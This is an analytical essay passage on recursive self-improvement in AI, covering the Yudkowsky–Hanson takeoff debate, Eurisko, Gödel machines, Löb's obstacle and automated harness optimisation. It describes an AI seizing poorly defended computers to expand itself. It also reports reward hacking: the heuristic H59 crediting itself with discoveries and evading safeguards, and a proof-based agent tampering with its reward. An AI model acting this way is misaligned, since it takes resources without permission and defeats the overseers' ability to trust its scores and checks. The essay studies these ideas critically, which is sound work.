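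Commenting on the essay, Phil Goetz made a related objection that the all-or-nothing intuition was convincing only if the process contained no negative feedback. He argued that research on a single subject needs exponentially more resources to keep producing results at the same rate, and that an AI studying how to improve itself would be doing such research. Yudkowsky asked for an example of negative feedback other than diminishing returns. The only one he could think of was bureaucracy slowing a growing economy, which he attributed to human stupidity and conflicting interests that an AI would not have. This left Goetz's point about resources largely unanswered, and it became the main subject of later work on the returns to research, including Yudkowsky's 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics".

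*Hard Takeoff*, published on 2 December 2008, adds causes of sudden growth that don't depend on recursion. The main one is an "overhang", a store of resources that an AI could suddenly begin to use. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more computing power legally. If ten thousand times the hardware makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the work still takes five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware, so a process that was fading could start to grow, as a reaction in a nuclear reactor does when someone adds uranium.

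Computer speed was another overhang. Processors of the time ran at two billion steps a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers already had more than enough hardware for human-level thought and lacked only the knowledge to use it. If so, the right idea could turn existing machines into very fast thinkers almost immediately.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

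Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was Yudkowsky's main opponent on the blog. He accepted that AI could make the economy grow much faster, but doubted that one system could pull ahead of the rest of the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people inventing technologies that built on one another.

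Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that help improve each other and to keep the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he counted at most three times in history when such mutual improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

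Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had the right vision, years of funding and a long head start, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its money and its members had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. He argued that most tools depend on thousands of small insights that a large community of makers and users gradually accumulates, and that a small group can't produce them all.

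Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A computer might make its user 10% better at certain problems, but the mouse did not design better mice. He added that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point. Hanson thought 10% was absurdly low for modern office tools. He also asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as "recursive", when writing or industry had also given people new things to improve. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant figure was the gain people could reinvest in making still better tools, and that most office work contributes nothing to it.

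I think Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about definitions in this exchange, since general productivity is a poor measure of feedback. But his answer doesn't support the small-team scenario. An AI improving itself might also need thousands of small insights, and its advantage would then depend on how quickly it could produce them all without outside help.

Yudkowsky based his own case for a single system on the brain. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. Likewise, a thousand scientists who read different papers and talk to each other are not equivalent to one mind that has read them all and can connect them directly. If general intelligence depends on a good architecture, whoever finds it first could overtake a much larger number of competitors. In *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagined two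 observers who have seen only evolution and are arguing about the first humans. The sceptic expects a modest gain in speed and does not foresee what language will make possible.

Hanson read the same history differently, thinking that humans had gained the ability to accumulate culture, which happens only once, and that culture then produced most of their later progress. On this view, an AI would have to acquire an enormous amount of content before it could compete with the world economy. Hanson also listed factors that determine how far a leader can get ahead. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrinks when competitors can copy each other, share technical standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several, including the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

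Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed more about how minds work than about economics. If thinking well depends on a few powerful ideas, one project could find them and get far ahead of the others. But many projects will advance together and trade what they learn if thinking well depends on a vast number of details.

They also argued about how an AI could turn intelligence into power. Yudkowsky suggested that it could order custom proteins from laboratories by mail and use them to build its own tiny factories. Hanson remarked that this was a lot to expect of a "week-old box" that had had no other visible effect on the world. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells, are already fairly general factories. That shows such manufacturing is possible in principle, but Yudkowsky's scenario assumed that the AI would know how to do it, and Hanson was asking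 how it would learn this without long experience of the physical world.

### Reception before 2015

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, backed much of this work. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published the debate as a book. The institute worried early on about the goals a self-improving machine would have. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) discussed how to design an AI with benevolent goals. He argued that such goals could survive self-modification, using Gandhi as an example. Gandhi doesn't want anyone killed, so he would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. When the institute tried to make this argument precise, it ran into the Löbian obstacle, a problem in logic about what a program can prove about its successor.

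Academic journals and publishers were slow to take up the idea. "Levels of Organization" dates from 2002 but was not printed until 2007, when it appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. They admitted that the work in the book had kept "a very low profile" in science until then.

Some researchers who did engage with the idea questioned its logic. J. S. Hall, who also wrote on self-improving AI, distinguished the ability to build a mind equal to one's own from the ability to build a better one. Suppose human intelligence is just sufficient, given enough time, to build an artificial mind equal to a human. That mind could then build another equal mind, but it does not follow that either the humans or the machine could build a better one, let alone keep doing so without limit. Hall's objection is a stronger version of the one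 to Good's argument, because it allows even the first improvement to fail.

The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that an intelligence explosion needs an "extendible" method, one that each new system can use again to create a better system. In 2012 the computer scientist Drew McDermott replied that no such method exists, with an argument based on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Muehlhauser (2012), defending the idea of an intelligence explosion, objected that McDermott's definition was too strict because it required each improved program to quickly solve every problem of a certain size in a very hard class, whereas an intelligence explosion needs only a program that vastly outperforms people.

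Muehlhauser was right about that, and the same reply works against most attempts to prove an intelligence explosion impossible. A theoretical limit matters in practice only if it is close to human ability. But refuting a proof of impossibility doesn't show that rapid improvement is likely.

The term's meaning broadened as it spread among researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's 2001 work but also applies it to cases where people still do almost all the work. Yudkowsky had objected to such broad uses in 2008. He thought that inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code needed separate names before anyone could ask whether they would have similar effects.

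### AlphaGo Zero and large neural networks

In 2017 Google's DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from human experts, but this one began with only the rules. A single neural network guided a search through possible moves, and the program trained the network on the results of games against itself. After three days it played far better than any human. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate. He argued that centuries of human knowledge about Go had turned out to be unnecessary, and that one laboratory had pulled ahead with a simpler design rather than components bought from many suppliers. He also wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did", and admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

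Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and powerful tool in a field that already had many. He said that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, so we can learn little about general intelligence from one tool's success at one game. He estimated that human-level AI across the whole economy might take centuries at past rates of progress.

Go was an unusually easy case for Yudkowsky's argument. A computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine the winner without error, so AlphaGo Zero had unlimited practice with accurate feedback. The program also wasn't recursive in his sense, since its learning rule, like that of Samuel's checkers program, never changed. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and concluded that very rapid gains might not require self-improvement.

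Large language models have since partly confirmed both men's predictions. One trained network can now write code, translate and discuss chemistry without a separate hand-built system for each, which favours Yudkowsky's belief in a few general methods. It also makes Hanson's estimate of centuries look far too long. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models first learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so the accumulated content Hanson stressed turned out to be essential. Their makers also needed vast computing power rather than one brilliant idea and a modest cluster. And since both OpenAI and Anthropic build such models, no single project has left all the others behind.

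Yudkowsky later conceded that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his 2008 view implied. He took this as a reason to expect further surprises, not to abandon foom. He remained confident that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann would improve itself explosively, but was less sure what would happen below that level.

Neural networks cause more trouble for the idea of seed AI. In Yudkowsky's five levels, the program that trains a network belongs at the metacognitive level, and the weights belong at the cognitive level. A model can read and edit the training program, which is ordinary code. But the weights are billions of numbers, and a model cannot inspect what each one does, just as people cannot inspect their own neurons. A model that finds a better training method does not improve its own thinking while it runs, as a seed AI would. Somebody has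 to use the method to train a new network, which takes time, data and expensive hardware.

One part of the theory survives this change fairly well. In *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky expected the full explosion to begin when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook, rather than when it could edit its own code. Such an AI would not need to read its own weights to invent a better way of training a network, just as human researchers do not need to read the connections in their own brains.

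## Early self-modifying programs and the demand for proof

When Yudkowsky began writing about seed AI in 1999, a program called Eurisko had already come fairly close to the idea. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed it at Stanford University from 1976 into the early 1980s. Eurisko could edit the rules it used for making discoveries, including its rules for editing rules. It had some successes, but it always depended on Lenat's help, and its self-improvement never became self-sustaining. Later theorists asked what a program would have to prove before rewriting itself.

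### Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, short for Automated Mathematician. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another recommended studying extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, AM's progress began to slow. The share of new concepts worth keeping fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and the program spent its time on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even.

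Lenat suspected that the heuristics were at fault, because he had written them for sets and AM was now working on numbers. In Eurisko he stored heuristics in the same format as any other concept, so that the program could apply them to each other. *EURISKO* (1983) gives an example. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and a general rule recommended trying to generalise anything that often succeeds. H12 began with a quick test of possible relevance, a list of conditions joined by "and". Eurisko made a copy that used "or" instead. The copy passed its quick test much more often but was actually relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, followed each only some of the time, and recorded the results. One rule that survived was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

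This meets the first section's test for recursive self-improvement because the surviving rule changed how Eurisko proposed later changes to its heuristics. It is also a small example of what Good called learning of type II.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet. Each ship has about 50 parameters, such as armour and engine size, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody could try every design. Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts from the rulebooks by hand and gave the program a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles and looked for rules that explained why one design beat another, then used those rules to choose further alterations. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most slow and heavily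 armoured, with many small weapons. This fleet won the 1981 national tournament. In its first battle there, it lost 50 ships, while the opponent lost all but one.

The organisers changed the rules for the 1982 tournament and published the final version only about a week before it began. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year, but many of Eurisko's general rules still held, such as choosing values near but not at an extreme. Eurisko won again, so one round of improvement had made the next one easier, though only between two versions of the same game. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Eurisko won a third time, and Lenat withdrew.

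Many of Eurisko's best ideas exploited loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit killed one person and left enough crew to run the ship. This didn't bother Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about naval warfare. But it shows that a program improving itself against a simulation gets better at the simulation, which includes exploiting its mistakes.

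### What Lenat had to do himself

Eurisko ran overnight, and every morning Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He sometimes recognised a valuable discovery that the program had missed, or an error that would have wasted a lot of time. He credited himself with 60% of the tournament victory and Eurisko with 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

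Lenat also had to catch false improvements. The program scored the worth of every heuristic, up to a maximum of 1,000, and a new one called H59 quickly reached 999. Lenat could not see why until he monitored it closely and found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is an early case of reward hacking, and it was hard to prevent because the heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote into the program. He finally made a small part of the code impossible for them to edit.

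Eurisko was least successful at changing its own machinery. It tried to speed up its code by substituting a faster equality test for a slower one, which occasionally helped but usually introduced a bug. Lenat had also stored the control loop, which selects the next task, in a form that Eurisko could edit, hoping the program would improve it. Edits to the control loop, the kind of self-modification that matters most in Yudkowsky's theory, "always resulted in bugs".

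### Why it stalled

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown focused mainly on how the programs represented concepts. AM stored each mathematical concept as a few lines of Lisp, a programming language closely tied to mathematics. Its definition of a "set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small edits to short definitions often produced something meaningful. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew to half a page, and the same kinds of edits mostly produced nonsense.

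Heuristics were harder to improve by editing from the start, because their conditions or actions could take up more than a page of code. Lenat and his colleagues spent years dividing them into smaller labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Edits to heuristics started producing useful new ones again only after this change. Eurisko found some of the new labels itself, but people did much of the work that made its self-improvement possible. Even then, 500 hours of work on mathematics produced only 11 valuable new heuristics, and none of them was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

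Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt both programs, reported a related problem in *Discovery Systems* (1987). The heuristic behind AM's most important step, from sets to numbers, could not process the kind of concept it had just produced, so AM used it only once. Haase concluded that discovery stops unless each round's results can serve as material for the next.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody had tested them rigorously. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, pointed out that Lenat had by then given three different reasons for AM's limits: it could not invent new heuristics, it represented concepts badly, and it lacked general knowledge of the world. Dietterich suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts happened to produce a lot of interesting mathematics, so even a search without heuristics would have found much of it. A student at Carnegie Mellon University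 had already rediscovered addition, division and logarithms by searching without heuristics. If Dietterich was right, heuristics contributed little to AM's success, and improving them was a less promising plan than Lenat had thought.

### The "bootstrap fallacy"

After half a century of such programs, many researchers called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", according to Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007). They argued mostly from experience that programs that learned could do so only within an area their designers had chosen, and that more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

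There was also a theoretical argument that any learner fast enough to be useful would be limited in what it could learn. Countless explanations fit any set of observations, so a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others. A strong bias makes learning fast in subjects it suits and poor in others.

Hall agreed that every self-improving machine so far had stopped improving, but he did not agree that every possible one must. Evolution also searches by trial and builds on the results, and by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. His main counterexample was science. An individual scientist may have the wrong bias and get stuck, but other scientists have different biases, and the community has not reached any obvious limit to what it can learn. A community of machines as capable as research scientists should be able to keep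 learning in the same way.

This is a good reply to the claim that open-ended improvement is impossible, but it doesn't show that improvement would be fast. Hall expected a slower takeoff than other writers did, because he thought a single human-level machine would not be enough to start one. Science also tests ideas differently from Eurisko, since a scientist's theory has to survive experiments by other people, whereas H59 could add itself to the record.

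Hall wrongly predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He thought so because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field, but it has since become one of the things AI does best.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter test than Eurisko's scores. He specified a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

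The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the world, using any ordinary learning method, while the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, such as the expected sum of all future rewards:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

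Here $s$ is the state of the machine, including its software, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It stops when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

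$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The switchbit is a single bit that determines whether the new program takes control at time $t_1$. Both sides of the theorem describe the same machine at the same moment, except for this bit. The theorem is that the machine can expect more reward by switching now than by keeping its present code and continuing to search. Once the machine has proved this, it sets the bit to 1 and runs the new program, which can replace everything, including the proof searcher.

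The test is demanding because it compares a rewrite with continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine 5% faster but delete its proof searcher, which would otherwise probably find a 50% speedup soon. The value of continuing to search includes that later speedup, so the theorem that the rewrite is better is false, and the rewrite should fail. A rewrite with the same 5% gain that keeps the searcher could pass, because the machine could still get the larger speedup afterwards.

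Schmidhuber calls a switch that passes the test "globally optimal". He means that, given the goal, the axioms and the original searcher, switching is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce later. The new program need not be the best possible one.

### Why useful proofs are hard to get

*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay, overstates the case when it calls the Gödel machine a beautiful idea that "cannot be built". The design is possible in principle, and the machine could prove some simple rewrites useful. For example, if it earns reward by pressing a lever and its current program is still making long preparations, a short proof may show that it should start pressing now. Proofs about more interesting changes are much harder to find.

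One reason is how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries all programs that might generate a proof, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. In a language with ten instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets $1/10^{20}$ of the time. If that program needs a million steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about $10^{26}$ steps, or some three billion years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proved that the search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but the factor in this example is $10^{20}$. The machine could remove such a factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would have to use the original, slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

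Schmidhuber's design allows for a better theorem prover, which would help but would not supply the axioms. To prove that a new way of controlling a robot will earn more reward, the machine needs a formal description of the robot's surroundings precise enough to settle the question. Schmidhuber replied that axioms can express uncertainty as probabilities, and that the machine only has to prove which option is better, not how good each one is. This is fair, but somebody still has to write down the right probabilities. Nobody knows how to do that for a neural network with billions of weights that writes software for the public, because it would take a formal account of what people will ask for and how the network will respond.

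Gödel also showed that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, so the machine would have to pass up some real improvements. A proof would show only that a change serves the machine's given goal, even if that goal is flawed. Schmidhuber noted that in an environment that rewards endless repetition of one action, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If it could prove that tampering with its reward signal would bring in more reward, it would meet the condition for doing so.

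### Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent that acts only on proof might be unable to approve a successor that does the same. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in 2013 in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then create further versions in a repeating pattern.

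Suppose an agent controls a water tank that must never overflow. It takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action achieves this goal, $G$. It now considers building a faster successor with the same goal and the same rule. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, or it would have little use for a faster one. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in $T$ for every action $b$ that it takes. If $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$", the agent knows

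$$\Box(b \rightarrow G)$$

and needs to conclude $b \rightarrow G$. This looks like a harmless step from "there is a proof" to "it is true". But the agent has to take the step inside $T$, so $T$ must be able to prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for the statements in question.

Löb's theorem, which the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, severely limits this. For any consistent system with enough arithmetic,

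$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". Unless $T$ can prove a statement, it cannot prove that its proof of that statement would be correct.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$. $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$ exactly when adding "not $\varphi$" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it is inconsistent. "Not $\varphi$" therefore contradicts $T$, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

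The agent can thus accept the successor's proofs only for actions that the agent itself can prove safe. It would have to check each action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor. The successor's proofs may all be correct, but the agent cannot establish this in advance. The agent also cannot add an axiom to $T$ stating that everything the extended system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the extended system would then prove every statement, and the agent could justify any action.

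The Gödel machine faces this difficulty too. Schmidhuber suggested that it might easily justify doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner is useful only if they are good, and the machine's only evidence for that is that it will have proved them good. Even this simple case may therefore need the step that Löb's theorem blocks. A rewrite that deletes the proof searcher avoids the problem, but the machine can't improve itself after that.

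The most direct remedy is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. Let $T_1$ contain everything in $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. An agent using $T_1$ can then trust one using $T_0$. $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. But each generation must reason in a weaker system than the last. An agent that starts with $T_{100}$ can have a line of 100 successors, and the last of them, which uses $T_0$, can't approve another in the same way.

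Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described a system that parent and successor can share. It contains a number $\kappa$ with no stated value, and the parent's conclusions about its successor hold for $\kappa - 1$ instead of $\kappa$. Each act of trust still lowers $\kappa$ by one, but because its starting value is never fixed, every generation can use the same axioms. This avoids the formal obstacle without really explaining why an agent should trust its own reasoning, and they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They had only a crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities.

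Yudkowsky showed how an agent's full trust in its future self can go wrong. In his example, an agent must press a button at some point, but may wait if it can prove that the button will be pressed later. If it fully trusts its future self, it can reason that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that it will do so on a later day. It can therefore wait today, and the same reasoning applies every day, so it never presses the button.

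### Prove it or measure it

An alternative to proof was to try a change and measure the result. Schmidhuber had done this before he proposed the Gödel machine. His "success-story algorithm" let a program change itself, including the way it made changes, and checked from time to time whether reward had come in faster since each change. If not, it undid the change. If a program earned two points an hour before a change and three afterwards, the change stayed, but a later check could undo it if the rate fell. Programs using this method solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe.

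Schmidhuber considered proof much more powerful in theory than measurement. Measuring how a change affects a machine over the rest of its life takes that whole time, so the machine could test only one change that way. A trial can also do permanent harm. But measurement requires no axioms about the world and no understanding of why a change works, so it applies to a neural network as easily as to a few lines of Lisp.

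Most later systems rely on measurement instead of proof, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and tests the results on benchmarks. Benchmarks do not provide the certainty of a proof, and they measure only how well the program performs now, whereas the target theorem takes into account the further improvements that a change makes possible. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that a coding agent's high benchmark score is not a reliable sign that its later modifications will be good ones.

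## Improving the harness while the model stays fixed

Trial and error works best when each trial takes little time and money and a bad change is easy to undo. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but a harness is ordinary code and text. A programmer can read an edit before using it, test it within hours, and restore the old file if it fails. Researchers can even improve the harness of a model whose weights are secret, because they only need to send the model text and receive its replies.

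Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, cite a benchmark on which changing the harness around the same model made a sixfold difference to the score. They add that cheating is easier to spot in code than in weights. If a harness has stored the answers to its practice questions, anyone who opens the file can see them.

### From prompts to harness code

In her July 2026 essay on harness engineering, Lilian Weng arranges this work by what researchers set out to optimise: first prompts, then context, workflow, harness code and finally the code of the optimiser, the program that proposes and tests changes to the rest. The bug-fixing agent from the first section can illustrate the first four stages. Its prompt might gain the sentence "run all the tests after the last edit". Its context might gain a file of lessons from earlier repairs. Its workflow might gain a review of every repair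 by a second copy of the model. If the system can edit the harness code, it can change all of these and the tools as well.

Each stage up to harness code gives the system more control over the agent. A prompt can only instruct the model to run the tests, and the model may not do it. Harness code can run them automatically and prevent the agent from finishing until they pass. The last stage instead changes how the system finds improvements.

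Weng thought recursive self-improvement was unlikely to begin with a model rewriting its own weights. Weng expected general methods for improving harnesses to replace hand-written rules first, and good harnesses to then let agents do the research that produces better models. Models would eventually absorb many harness improvements, Weng predicted, much as clever prompts became less important once models followed instructions well. According to the newsletter Latent Space, many readers thought the essay moved the idea of recursive self-improvement from the weights to the harness.

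### Automated Design of Agentic Systems

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used GPT-4 as a "meta agent" to write agents that ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

The meta agent receives an archive of earlier agents and their scores. The archive starts with well-known human designs, such as one in which several copies of a model debate the answer. The meta agent describes a new design in words, writes it as a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer, and reviews the draft twice to make sure it is new. If the function crashes during testing, the meta agent has up to five tries to fix it. The new agent then goes into the archive with its score on a set of validation questions.

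Keeping weak designs in the archive as well as strong ones proved useful. On ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, the best agent used an elaborate feedback system to refine its answers. It combined ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, in agents that did not score especially well.

After 30 rounds on a set of mathematics problems, the best agent solved 53.4% of the test questions, compared with 39.0% for the best human-designed one. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose only from 31.6% to 34.6%, which is within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggested that a better harness can prevent calculation errors but can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

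### Meta-Harness

The meta agent in that system saw the code and score of each earlier agent, but not a record of what the agent had done. Meta-Harness provides this record. It keeps a folder for each harness it tests, with the code, scores and traces (logs of the prompts, tool calls and outputs from each run). One test can produce up to ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a model can read at once. Meta-Harness therefore uses a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to search the folders with ordinary file commands and propose new harnesses. In the most demanding experiment, the agent typically read 82 files before each proposal.

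The proposer edits a single Python program that controls the prompts, memory, information retrieval and order of work. It can change one line or rewrite the whole program. If a quick check shows that the new harness runs, the system tests it and keeps the results, good or bad. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in a few hours. At the end, the system returns the harnesses with the best trade-offs between accuracy and the amount of text the model has to read.

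The traces made a large difference. In a text classification experiment, the median harness reached 50.0% accuracy when the proposer could read everything and 34.6% without the traces. Adding summaries written by a language model raised the latter only to 34.9%.

One example of how the proposer used its records comes from a run on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The proposer's first two harnesses each fixed a plausible bug and also changed the prompt, and their scores fell by 5.6 and 6.7 points. In round 3 the proposer noted that both had the new prompt, which told the agent to clean up and had led it to delete things it still needed. It tried the bug fixes with the old prompt, and the score was only 1.1 points below the starting level. Three more attempts to change the existing steps also failed.

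In round 7 the proposer left those steps alone and added a new one. Before the first call to the model, the harness runs a command that lists the files in the working folder, the installed programming languages and the available memory, and adds the result to the prompt. Agents usually spend their first two to four turns finding this out. The addition took about 80 lines of code and produced the best harness of the run.

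With Claude Opus 4.6, the final harness solved 76.4% of the 89 tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two human-written harnesses the search started from. The difference is about one and a half tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same tasks to search for the harness and to score it. The result shows that an automatic search can compete with expert engineers, but it is weak evidence that the search did better.

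### Self-Harness

In most of these experiments, a strong agent improved the harness of a weaker model. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead had each model improve its own harness. Each harness started with a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands. The model could edit certain parts of it, such as the opening instruction, the advice on checking results, the limits on tool use and an initially empty list of helper agents.

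Each round starts with failure mining. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the evaluation system labels each failure with what the test rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and which general habit was responsible. It groups failures only if all three labels match, because failures with the same outcome can need different edits. For example, two runs might both exceed the time limit, one because the agent repeated a failing command and the other because it kept exploring after it had found what it needed.

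The model then drafts several edits while running in its current harness. It receives the groups of failures, descriptions of behaviour worth preserving and summaries of edits it has already tried. Each edit must address one cause of failure and change only the part of the harness needed to do so. The model must also write down what it expects each edit to do and what the edit might break.

Finally, the system tests every edit on the tasks that supplied the failures and on a held-out set that the model never sees. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ are the changes in the number of successes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit when

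$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0.$$

An edit that gains five successes on the first set but loses one on the held-out set therefore fails, even though total successes rise by four. The system merges passing edits into the next version of the harness and logs the others.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and AppWorld (simulated everyday apps, such as those for payments and music). The table shows the percentage of held-out attempts that succeeded with the first and last harnesses.

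| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

Every score rose, but some of the samples are small. The Terminal-Bench percentages are based on 42 attempts, two at each of 21 tasks, so MiniMax M2.5 gained nine successes and the other two models gained six each. These gains are probably also somewhat inflated, because the same held-out tasks were used to choose which edits to keep. GLM-5's result on AppWorld is much stronger evidence, with 66 more successes in 180 attempts.

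### What the accepted edits do

Most of the edits are advice an experienced colleague might give. On Terminal-Bench, MiniMax M2.5's final harness includes instructions to create a first version of the required file early and improve it later. It also corrects a formatting mistake in the use of images, and after 50 tool messages it prompts the agent to stop, summarise its evidence and choose the smallest remaining step. Qwen3.5's harness includes a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged, and GLM-5's includes an instruction to install tools so that they last beyond the current session.

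On SWE-bench Verified, the edits mainly make the agent check its repair before submitting it. GLM-5's large gain on AppWorld came from two rules: the agent must read every page of a list before changing any records, and it must not return a written answer when the task only calls for an action. In one payment task, the original agent read only the first page of transactions and added an unnecessary answer. The second rule mostly helps the model meet the benchmark's requirements, so part of the gain may reflect little improvement in its ability to use apps.

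*SIA*, a paper on combining harness edits with training the weights, reports that harness edits tend to improve basic software engineering, such as reading outputs correctly and retrying after errors, but rarely add reasoning about the subject itself. The examples in *BOXBOX* (2026), which applies harness editing to making software run faster, are similar. One edit makes the agent alternate between the old and new versions when a measured speedup is close to random variation, and another reconnects to a command-line session that has closed unexpectedly.

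Meta-Harness produced some exceptions. For olympiad mathematics, it wrote a program that sorts problems into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, then uses a different method for each group to find similar solved problems. One of its text-classification harnesses has the model make a first guess, then looks up examples that support or contradict it. These procedures do depend on the subject, although the model still does the reasoning.

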